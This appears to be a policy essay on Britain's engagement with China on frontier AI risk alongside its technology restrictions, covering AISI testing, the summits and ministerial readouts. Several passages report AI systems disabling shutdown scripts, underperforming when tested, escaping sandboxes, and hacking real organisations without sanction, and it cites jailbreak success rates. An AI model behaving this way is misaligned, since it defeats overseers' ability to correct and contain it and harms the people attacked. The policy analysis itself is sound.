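# Can Britain cooperate with China on AI safety while competing on AI technology?

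## Britain's two policies toward Chinese AI

The British government has two policies toward artificial intelligence (AI) in China. The first, called engagement, is to discuss with China the risk that very capable AI systems will cause harm on a mass scale, through official contact with Chinese bodies and unofficial contact that the government supports. The second is to restrict the access of Chinese buyers, investors and researchers to advanced chips and other sensitive technology, the companies that own it, and some of the research behind it.

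Britain's two policies toward Chinese AI have been in tension from the start. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, invited China to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and his predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider. Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Yet his government's foreign policy review that year had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and an earlier government had barred the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G phone networks.

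Three years later, Britain still seems to be pursuing both policies. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The declaration refers only to "hostile actors" and never names China, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman nonetheless objected to exclusive groupings. Two weeks after the declaration, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that he wanted an AI accord from the G20, which includes China (The Straits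 Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The main steps between the summit and the G20 plan:

- November 2023: More than 25 countries, China and the United States among them, sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election and Keir Starmer succeeds Sunak.
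- February 2025: The government renames its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI).
- January 2026: Starmer visits Beijing.
- July 2026: Burnham becomes prime minister.
- September 2026: Burnham promises the United Nations that AI will be at the heart of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, as reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).
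- November 2026: Burnham sets out the "Manchester Compact" he wants G20 leaders to agree on 27–28 November 2027, dates that appear in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Both policies have outlasted two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, so neither looks like a single leader's whim.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

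Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and plan a journey, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. A frontier model may be unremarkable within a year, but being overtaken doesn't make it less dangerous. If it could break into a company's network in February, it can still do so in August, when far more people may have something like it.

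Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, and it comes in three kinds. People may misuse a model, for instance to attack a power grid or help make a biological weapon. A system may cause harm by accident when it fails at a job people rely on it to do. Or people may lose control of a system, which then keeps doing something its operators do not want and cannot stop.

Small versions of some of this have already happened. Burnham said AI tools had assisted an attack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline in November 2026, though investigators had not established who was behind it. In an example of loss of control, agents made by OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) lists that episode among the worries that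 Washington and Beijing share. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had warned in a 2025 letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

AISI's directors went further in November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) addressed the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement. Burnham read MPs the directors' conclusion that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than the means of supervising and controlling it. The directors also said they were highly uncertain. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, and the case for expecting one rests on test results, incidents like these and where the trend seems to lead.

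### Why China matters

China matters to this because its companies make some of the world's leading models and release many of them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on private machines and alter. Once a developer releases these parameters, it permanently loses the ability to watch for abuse, ban users or withdraw the model, all of which a company that keeps its parameters private can do. Users can also remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model.

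The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how close these models come to the frontier in hacking. Testers gave two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short cyber tasks ranging from novice to expert level, and also tested them on simulated company networks. They then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier.

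CAISI (2026), AISI's counterpart in the American government, assessed abilities beyond hacking and reached a similar result. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that its overall abilities were level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

However, a lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match them. The joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published in July, supports that warning. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached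 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so a well-run real company would be a harder target, though a small, badly protected one might not be. Chinese developers are behind, but they are close enough that an agreement on catastrophic risk without them would leave out the makers of some of the models that are hardest to withdraw once released.

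### What Britain brings

Britain's main asset in any such conversation is AISI, which the government set up in November 2023. One of the founding arguments for it was that only governments can run tests touching on national security, because the testers need "very sensitive knowledge", as the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* puts it. This is a good argument for a state tester, but it is also a reason AISI cannot simply share its files with Beijing.

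The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. The technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the increase in annual funding depends on how many years that money has to cover. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts at roughly an eighth of the institute's budget.

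AISI has built up a long testing record with this money. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* records joint pre-release tests with the US of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and work on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It also records that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and published an inquiry into why one of the models behaved that way. Prompt disclosure probably helps AISI's standing with other governments, but the incident shows that testing dangerous abilities carries some risk.

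The institute's change of name in 2025 both helps and hinders engagement with China. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the renamed body would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, working with the national security community. That drops the subjects on which London and Beijing were least likely to agree, but it also ties the institute more closely to people whose job includes guarding against Chinese espionage.

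AISI has no enforcement powers, and AI companies give it access voluntarily, as a Bloomberg column in Mint points out. Those companies are mostly American. The UK government describes Britain as home to "world-leading AI companies and research institutions", but the claim is easier to defend for the research institutions than for the companies. Britain's main public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. But few frontier developers are British-owned, and Google DeepMind, the best-known one in London, belongs to the American company Alphabet. The Budget provides £140 million for "Sovereign AI", a programme to back home-grown companies, which the trade body techUK considers modest by global standards in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

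Britain can therefore take part as a tester and a host, but it has little frontier technology of its own to withhold or offer. In his United Nations speech in September, Burnham called the country an "honest broker" and also announced an AI alliance with the United States. In November he offered other countries AISI's "capabilities and expertise", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, but did not say which countries. The restrictions depend heavily on whether the offer includes China and how much of AISI's expertise it covers.

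### What separation means

Separation means running engagement and technology restrictions so that neither weakens the other and nobody trades one against the other. This requires more than having both at once, which Washington does. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions, while American limits on chip sales to China stayed in place and the Commerce Department added new ones. Talks can evidently survive restrictions, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether either policy suffered because of the other.

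Separation can fail through a capability leak, in which knowledge shared for safety helps the other side build stronger or more dangerous AI. For example, evaluators testing whether a model can break into a network have to learn how to get the most out of it. If British evaluators taught these methods to a Chinese laboratory, its staff could spot dangers in their own model sooner, but they might also learn how to improve its performance. Engagement would then partly defeat the purpose of the restrictions.

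Legitimation is the standing or approval that a government gains when others treat it as a partner. It requires no transfer of technology, and a signing ceremony can be enough to confer it. It damages the restrictions politically, because ministers who have just praised Beijing as a responsible steward of AI will find it harder to tell companies and allies that China is too dangerous to sell to. Truss made a similar complaint in 2023. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy".

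Either government can use linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another. Days before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House thought that Beijing was keeping open the option of a late withdrawal, particularly after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. China attended and signed the declaration, but a restriction that Britain had not written might have kept its most important guest away. The 2023 review said that Britain's cooperation with China "will depend on the choices China makes", and if ministers meant that literally, they were promising linkage too.

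How much of this counts as failure depends on the test. Under a strict test, neither policy can affect the other at all. The restrictions would have to work just as well without engagement, and Chinese officials would have to attend, talk and share just as much without the restrictions. It is hard to believe that any two policies toward the same government could pass, and the hesitation before Bletchley suggests that Britain's never have.

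A practical test is whether each policy's benefits justify the damage it does to the other. Suppose a joint exercise on testing methods moved the best Chinese models two weeks closer to the frontier, which they trail by several months, and gave each government a reliable way to warn the other about a runaway AI agent. Many supporters of the restrictions would accept that trade, but hardly any would if the exercise closed the whole gap.

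These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the effect of a leak to the nearest week. This is a weakness of the practical test, because officials who want a meeting will tend to conclude that it would do little harm. It would help to set the limits before talks begin and to be stricter about irreversible damage. Beijing can return to talks after boycotting a meeting, but Britain can't take back a method once a laboratory has learned it, so even a modest chance of a serious leak may deserve more caution than a probable boycott.

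## The case that frontier AI risk is a shared interest

Engagement is worth some damage to the restrictions only if Britain benefits from it. Its supporters usually argue that Britain does, because it shares an interest with China in preventing catastrophic AI risk. Some harm from AI crosses borders, so a failure of either country's safeguards can hurt the other. Each therefore gains when the other is more careful, even if they agree about nothing else.

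Some of the harm clearly crosses borders. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of someone in any country using AI to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks. But a shared interest doesn't by itself show that two governments need to talk. Suppose a safeguard costs a Chinese developer £10 million and prevents £6 million of expected harm in China and £8 million in Britain. (Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability.) The two countries together would gain, but China would spend £10 million to prevent £6 million of harm to itself. If the safeguard prevented £12 million of harm in China, Beijing would have reason to require it without British encouragement.

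Engagement is useful when much of the harm falls on other countries, which calls for a bargain, or when a government underestimates the harm to its own country, which calls for evidence. How often either is true depends on the kind of risk.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Britain and China share a worry about the misuse of AI by people who answer to no government. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that no country wants a terrorist to be able to develop a bioweapon easily, whichever country's model helped. Singer treats this as a security interest that Britain and China already share. An infectious disease would also probably spread to the country whose model helped to make it.

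Hacking is less of a shared risk, because an attack on a British hospital may do no harm in China and because governments hack each other. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger his country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. British officials worry about Chinese models for much the same reason. Each side would like the other's tools to be weaker, but that gives neither a reason to weaken its own. Their shared interest is probably limited to preventing attacks by criminals and terrorists, and attacks that nobody meant to launch.

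Accidents mostly hurt the people who rely on the system. If a model that schedules trains in Chengdu fails, passengers in Chengdu are the ones harmed, and the Chinese authorities already have a strong reason to prevent it. Britain has a smaller stake, mainly because British firms may use the same model or copy its design. Each country could gain by hearing about the other's failures early, and sharing that information takes little bargaining.

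The interest comes closest to being fully shared on loss of control, because an agent that nobody controls is of no use to anyone. American and Chinese models have both provided small examples. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, a closed environment, in which AISI was testing it. But the danger comes partly from building more capable systems quickly, and those who do so may be rewarded for it.

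### Why a shared danger may not produce caution

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two countries at the frontier can each race or be cautious, which means testing their models thoroughly and delaying them when tests go badly. If only one races, it takes the lead and gains a certain number of points, while the other loses the same number. Each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident, in which both countries would lose 100 points each. Each racer therefore lowers both countries' expected scores by 10 points. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

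| | If the lead is worth 5 | If the lead is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | Racer −5, other −15 | Racer +5, other −25 |
| Both race | −20 each | −20 each |

When the lead is worth 5, a country that races alone gains 5 and loses 10. If the other country is already racing, joining it lowers a country's payoff from −15 to −20. Mutual caution is therefore stable. Neither country can do better by changing course on its own, because both fear an accident more than losing the lead.

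When the lead is worth 15, racing leaves a country 5 points better off whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up at −20, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

The accident is equally likely and equally terrible in both versions. The result depends on how much a country is assumed to value the lead compared with the harm it expects to bring on itself by racing. Nobody wins if AI escapes human control, but that doesn't show that anyone will be careful.

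A government's choice depends as much on how dangerous it thinks racing is as on what it values. One that thinks racing adds 3 points to the chance of an accident, rather than 10, expects to lose only 3 points and will race for a lead worth 5. The game also assumes that the second racer adds as much danger as the first. Suppose instead that the first racer creates most of the danger and the second adds only 2 points. With a lead worth 5, each country would then be cautious if it expected the other to be, and would race if it didn't. Talks could do a lot of good in that case, because each side would need only reassurance that the other would be cautious.

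In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough. Each country would need to be able to detect cheating by the other and respond to it. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, thinks that is impossible with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as he said in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The United States and China both appear to value the lead in AI highly. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation ahead in AI "wins". In China, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a five-stage plan in September 2026 for AI that improves itself. They argued that automating parts of AI research could become a competitive advantage, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Z.ai said it would put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion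 fundraising into its next models and a "fully self-training system". AI that improves itself is close to what AISI's directors warned Burnham about, so the competitive advantage and the danger may well grow together.

Britain has few frontier AI developers of its own, so it would gain little from an American or Chinese lead in AI but would suffer from an accident in either country. As an American ally, it would still lose something if China pulled ahead, but its interest in caution on both sides is simpler than either country's.

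### What Chinese officials say about the risk

Much depends on what each government believes about AI risk. The fullest Chinese statements come from TC260, a standards committee that Carnegie Endowment (2025) called China's most influential AI standards body. It has published an AI safety framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In the first version, the committee said nobody could rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

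TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some AI models, when told to shut down, have already altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them. It also reports that others detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and that some broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to raise their scores. In its preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps improve itself or its successors. It calls for vigilance about whether this could outrun human foresight and control.

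A safety researcher in London would recognise all of this, and the committee shares AISI's concerns about open-weight models. But it also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain, and accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies to hold back others' development. A Chinese negotiator could therefore raise British restrictions as a safety problem under Beijing's own definition of safety, which makes it harder to keep safety cooperation separate from technological competition.

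Similar warnings have appeared at a higher level. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article, which some readers take as the journal's own view, does not call for a slowdown.

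Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents line by line, marking each mention of a risk or a way of governing it, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and they settled disagreements about the marking by discussion instead of formally measuring how often the markers agreed. The overlap also doesn't show how much either government would give up to avoid these risks.

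### Binding rules and published tests

Beijing's requirements for developers are better evidence of how much it would give up, but there is less of that evidence. Framework 3.0 is guidance. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to monitor them.

China has binding AI rules, the most important of which are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. These apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Depending on the service, a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and officials can inspect its training data and algorithms. After launch, it must govern content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

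However, Zhao points out that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The rules are therefore weakest for open-weight models, the Chinese models that Britain has most reason to worry about.

Rules for agents are developing faster. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first. An enforceable standard would be much better evidence of Beijing's intentions than another list of risks.

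The fullest published safety testing seems to come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the lab tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. Its follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and models that try to copy themselves, and proposes ways to reduce the risks.

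Chinese AI companies are less forthcoming. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

Their models' safeguards have also been weak. The *Foreign Affairs* essay reports that when American government researchers used standard tricks for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. That model is now old, but in 2026 AISI's testers found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and usually complied when asked again.

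*AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, has since reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and new curbs on Kimi's use for cyber offence in October. But Concordia's monitoring for early 2026 found that safety against loss of control had stagnated, even as safeguards against misuse were improving.

### What a short lag means for Britain

These habits matter to Britain because Chinese models are close behind. The reliability of the estimated 4 to 7 month lag in hacking depends on how the AI Security Institute designed its July 2026 study. On the short tasks, each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the study provides the least evidence about the skills that are rarest among human hackers.

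On the simulated company network, where each model had ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model of similar age that was not at the cyber frontier. The headline range therefore overstates DeepSeek's ability in long attacks, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The study probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because the testers made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

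AISI also warned against extending the result to other abilities. A model five months behind in hacking could be two months behind in chemistry, or a year behind in running a long research project. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag of open models at four to eight months, but it used external data, so the similar range is at best weak support for the cyber figure.

The lag gives Britain's network defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the same lag applied to the leading models of April 2026, that time would have run out between August and November, though AISI did not predict this. Such abilities may be cheap to use when they arrive. A full attack run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro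 did not get as far.

Because Chinese models are only a short way behind, Britain has reason both to compete with China on AI technology and to cooperate with it on safety. Every month that restrictions add to the lag gives hospitals and banks another month to repair their systems. If Chinese models were ten years behind, London could largely ignore how their developers tested them. But restrictions that delay a dangerous ability by a few months leave Britain exposed afterwards to decisions about safeguards and release that are made in Beijing and Hangzhou, beyond the reach of British law.

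### Doubts about Beijing's motives

Some sceptics think the resemblance between Chinese and Western warnings is superficial. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that China's main debate is about control and speed. The party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy without weakening its control of information and social order. When Chen Yixin set out six categories of AI risk in September 2026, he began with political security, including the danger that a fake recording of a senior leader might cause unrest. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so foreign readers can easily interpret it in the way they hope is meant.

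Lee is persuasive about priorities, because a company that can lose its business over what its chatbot says about politics will probably test for that before it tests whether the chatbot helps to make a pathogen. But two governments can share an interest for different reasons. A ruling party preoccupied with control has its own reasons to fear AI that escapes human control, and models that disable their shutdown scripts have little to do with censorship. Lee also accepts that China has people who work on frontier risk, but says they appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

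Another suspicion is that Beijing talks about safety in order to catch up. The country behind gains if the leader slows down, and it may also gain useful knowledge from safety talks. But if Beijing wanted to slow the Americans, it had an opportunity in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowing of frontier development. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering".

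This doesn't clear Beijing of the charge, because Amodei also wanted to block chip sales to China and restrict unauthorised distillation. Those measures gave a Chinese official competitive reasons to refuse, whatever he thought about the danger. The episode suggests Beijing judges safety proposals partly by who would benefit, as Washington does.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China's leaders were considering AI safety but had not made up their minds about it, at least before Mythos appeared. If he is right, evidence and argument from abroad might still influence them.

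### Whether London matters

Even if China's concern is genuine, that may not mean Britain should be the one to talk to Beijing about it. The *Foreign Affairs* essay calls the United States and China the two dominant powers, whose choices will determine how AI turns out. At a London roundtable held by Aspen Digital and Chatham House in October 2024, participants said bluntly that Britain could not outcompete China in AI. They thought Britain could bring other countries together, but a country can do that and still have very little influence over what the others decide. Washington and Beijing also now have their own AI dialogue.

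Singer's case for a British role rests on Bletchley, where he thinks Britain served as a bridge between the two powers. He proposed that Britain and China work on three things, taken from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

- emergency preparedness, with agreed ways to convene the safety authorities of different countries and a minimum set of precautions;
- a safety assurance framework, to stop the development and release of models that show certain levels of risk;
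- independent research into verification, so that governments can check what developers claim about their own tests.

Singer thought these proposals were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Britain knows. He ruled out engagement on China's content rules, which conflict with British commitments to free expression, and wanted Britain to screen technical exchanges for anything that might strengthen Chinese AI.

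But he was writing in 2024, and Britain is less valuable as a bridge now that American and Chinese officials have begun meeting directly. The better argument for a British role is now technical. At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes the talks' failure to this mismatch. It suggests that AISI could discuss risk management with each country separately and continue those discussions when US-China relations deteriorate.

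This kind of work has drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a new TC260 working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China*. Any such scheme would need foreign testers whose work Chinese experts respect, and AISI is an obvious candidate.

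Britain has a better chance of changing what Washington and Beijing believe about the danger than how highly they value the lead, which it can do little about. In the game, a change in belief can be enough to make a racing country cautious. AISI has tested both American and Chinese models, and its finding that a Chinese model got out of a sandbox may be harder for Beijing to dismiss than a warning from an American competitor. But a published result has limited effect if Chinese evaluators can't question the people who produced it.

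## Channels between London and Beijing on AI risk

British and Chinese officials have discussed AI at international summits, on ministers' visits and in at least one meeting devoted to the subject, and have issued many public statements. There is much less evidence that technical information has passed between the two governments, or that either has acted differently as a result. Britain shares much more with its allies, and has done so since the first summit.

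### Bletchley Park, November 2023

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that countries lacked the shared understanding of AI's risks they needed to deal with them together. He wanted governments to agree the first international statement on those risks, and proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Both proposals needed China's participation because it was one of the two main AI powers. Sunak also promised to make the work of Britain's new AI Safety Institute "available to the world".

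China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. He spoke at the opening session on the first day, and his delegation joined the discussions on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that he closed it by proposing that every country have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes work together as a network. A year later nine countries and the European Union launched such a network without China.

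Wu also raised technological competition, defending the open release of AI models and saying that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at an American think tank, took the second remark as a reference to US chip export controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

China signed the declaration the same day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023, affirms that AI should be safe and "human-centric", and commits the signatories to work together on identifying and reducing its risks. It doesn't oblige anyone to test a model or report an accident. Truss had predicted that China would not abide by anything agreed at the summit, but the declaration requires so little that a breach would be hard to identify.

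China's part in the second day is harder to establish. According to The Japan Times (2023), Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain declined to explain why. Reuters reported that day that the talks had not included Chinese representatives, but the next day China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, also said he attended closed-door meetings of government leaders. Horsfall's account in the South China Morning Post, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, fits both reports: Chinese officials came on both days, but Britain did not invite them to one meeting, on the safety and security risks of AI.

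That was probably the session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union as taking part, along with ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. The governments planned to:

- work towards shared methods of testing models;
- explore lending each other staff;
- collaborate on research into the science of AI safety;
- share test results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

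Most of the practical work agreed at Bletchley went into a document that China did not sign. Sunak still presented the declaration as a vindication. Some people had told him not to invite China, and others had said he would never get its agreement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) replied that "Both were wrong". China did sign the declaration, but Sunak had kept the harder subject for a smaller group.

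### The later summits

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. China joined the ministers' day but did not sign the ministers' statement. It had no part in the leaders' session, which had the same membership as the Bletchley testing session. The most concrete Chinese contribution came from the AI company Zhipu, which signed the developers' safety commitments.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed another general declaration.

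China signed the Paris summit's statement and Britain did not. The later summits' shift toward economic development and access to AI, subjects on which China had little trouble signing, explains this better than a stronger Chinese commitment to AI safety does. The summits still bring Chinese and British officials together, which has some value, but they have moved away from the catastrophic risks that were Sunak's reason for inviting China.

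### Ministers' visits

Outside the summits, much of the known contact on AI has come through prime ministers and foreign secretaries. After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, known as a readout, and the British and Chinese readouts tend to describe AI quite differently.

David Lammy, then foreign secretary, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing in October 2024. Singer's Carnegie Endowment essay on the two countries' shared interest appeared just before the trip, and the British government seems to have agreed with it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Readout* lists "the safe use of AI" as an area for cooperation, along with the green transition, development and global health.

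When Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited London in February 2025, the emphasis was on AI as a business. The Chinese foreign ministry afterwards listed AI with financial services and clean energy as fields for closer collaboration, according to the China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*. *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, likewise grouped AI with energy and technology.

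Starmer's visit in January 2026 was the highest-level meeting of the series, but on the public evidence it did the least for AI safety. Neither government recorded any discussion of AI risk. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) does not mention AI. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2026), Xi suggests that the two countries pursue "joint research and commercial application" in AI, life sciences and green energy.

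Xi's suggestion affects whether Britain can separate cooperation on safety from competition on technology, because it concerns the technology that Britain restricts. A British minister who endorses "cooperation on AI" may mean that both countries should guard against AI agents escaping human control, while a Chinese minister may hear an offer of laboratories and customers. The vague phrase makes meetings easier, but it also makes it less clear which kinds of cooperation Britain's restrictions rule out.

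Accounts differ most clearly on Yvette Cooper's visit in June 2026. Cooper, who had succeeded Lammy, met Wang and China's vice-president, Han Zheng, in Beijing before flying to Shenzhen, a centre of the technology industry. She told the Press Association that she had raised AI safety with both men and wanted global standards involving the United Nations, according to The Independent's *Yvette Cooper vows to continue raising Jimmy Lai case with Chinese government* (2026). She compared these to international nuclear standards, on which Britain and China had worked together despite their differences. In Shenzhen she argued for international cooperation on AI safety and security, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*.

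The Chinese summaries contain none of this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) reports that Cooper offered deeper cooperation in "trade, finance, energy, artificial intelligence, climate change and other fields", and that Wang asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies. The ministry's *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026) describes AI as a field of common interest, again without mentioning safety.

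Readouts are selective, so the Chinese omission doesn't show that Cooper invented the conversation. Her account is good evidence that she raised the subject, but almost no evidence of how Wang and Han replied. If either had made a promise about AI safety, she would have had good reason to announce it. The Chinese ministry could easily have recorded a shared concern about AI safety, since Chinese officials discuss the risks quite freely elsewhere, but it probably thought it more useful to present Britain as an economic partner.

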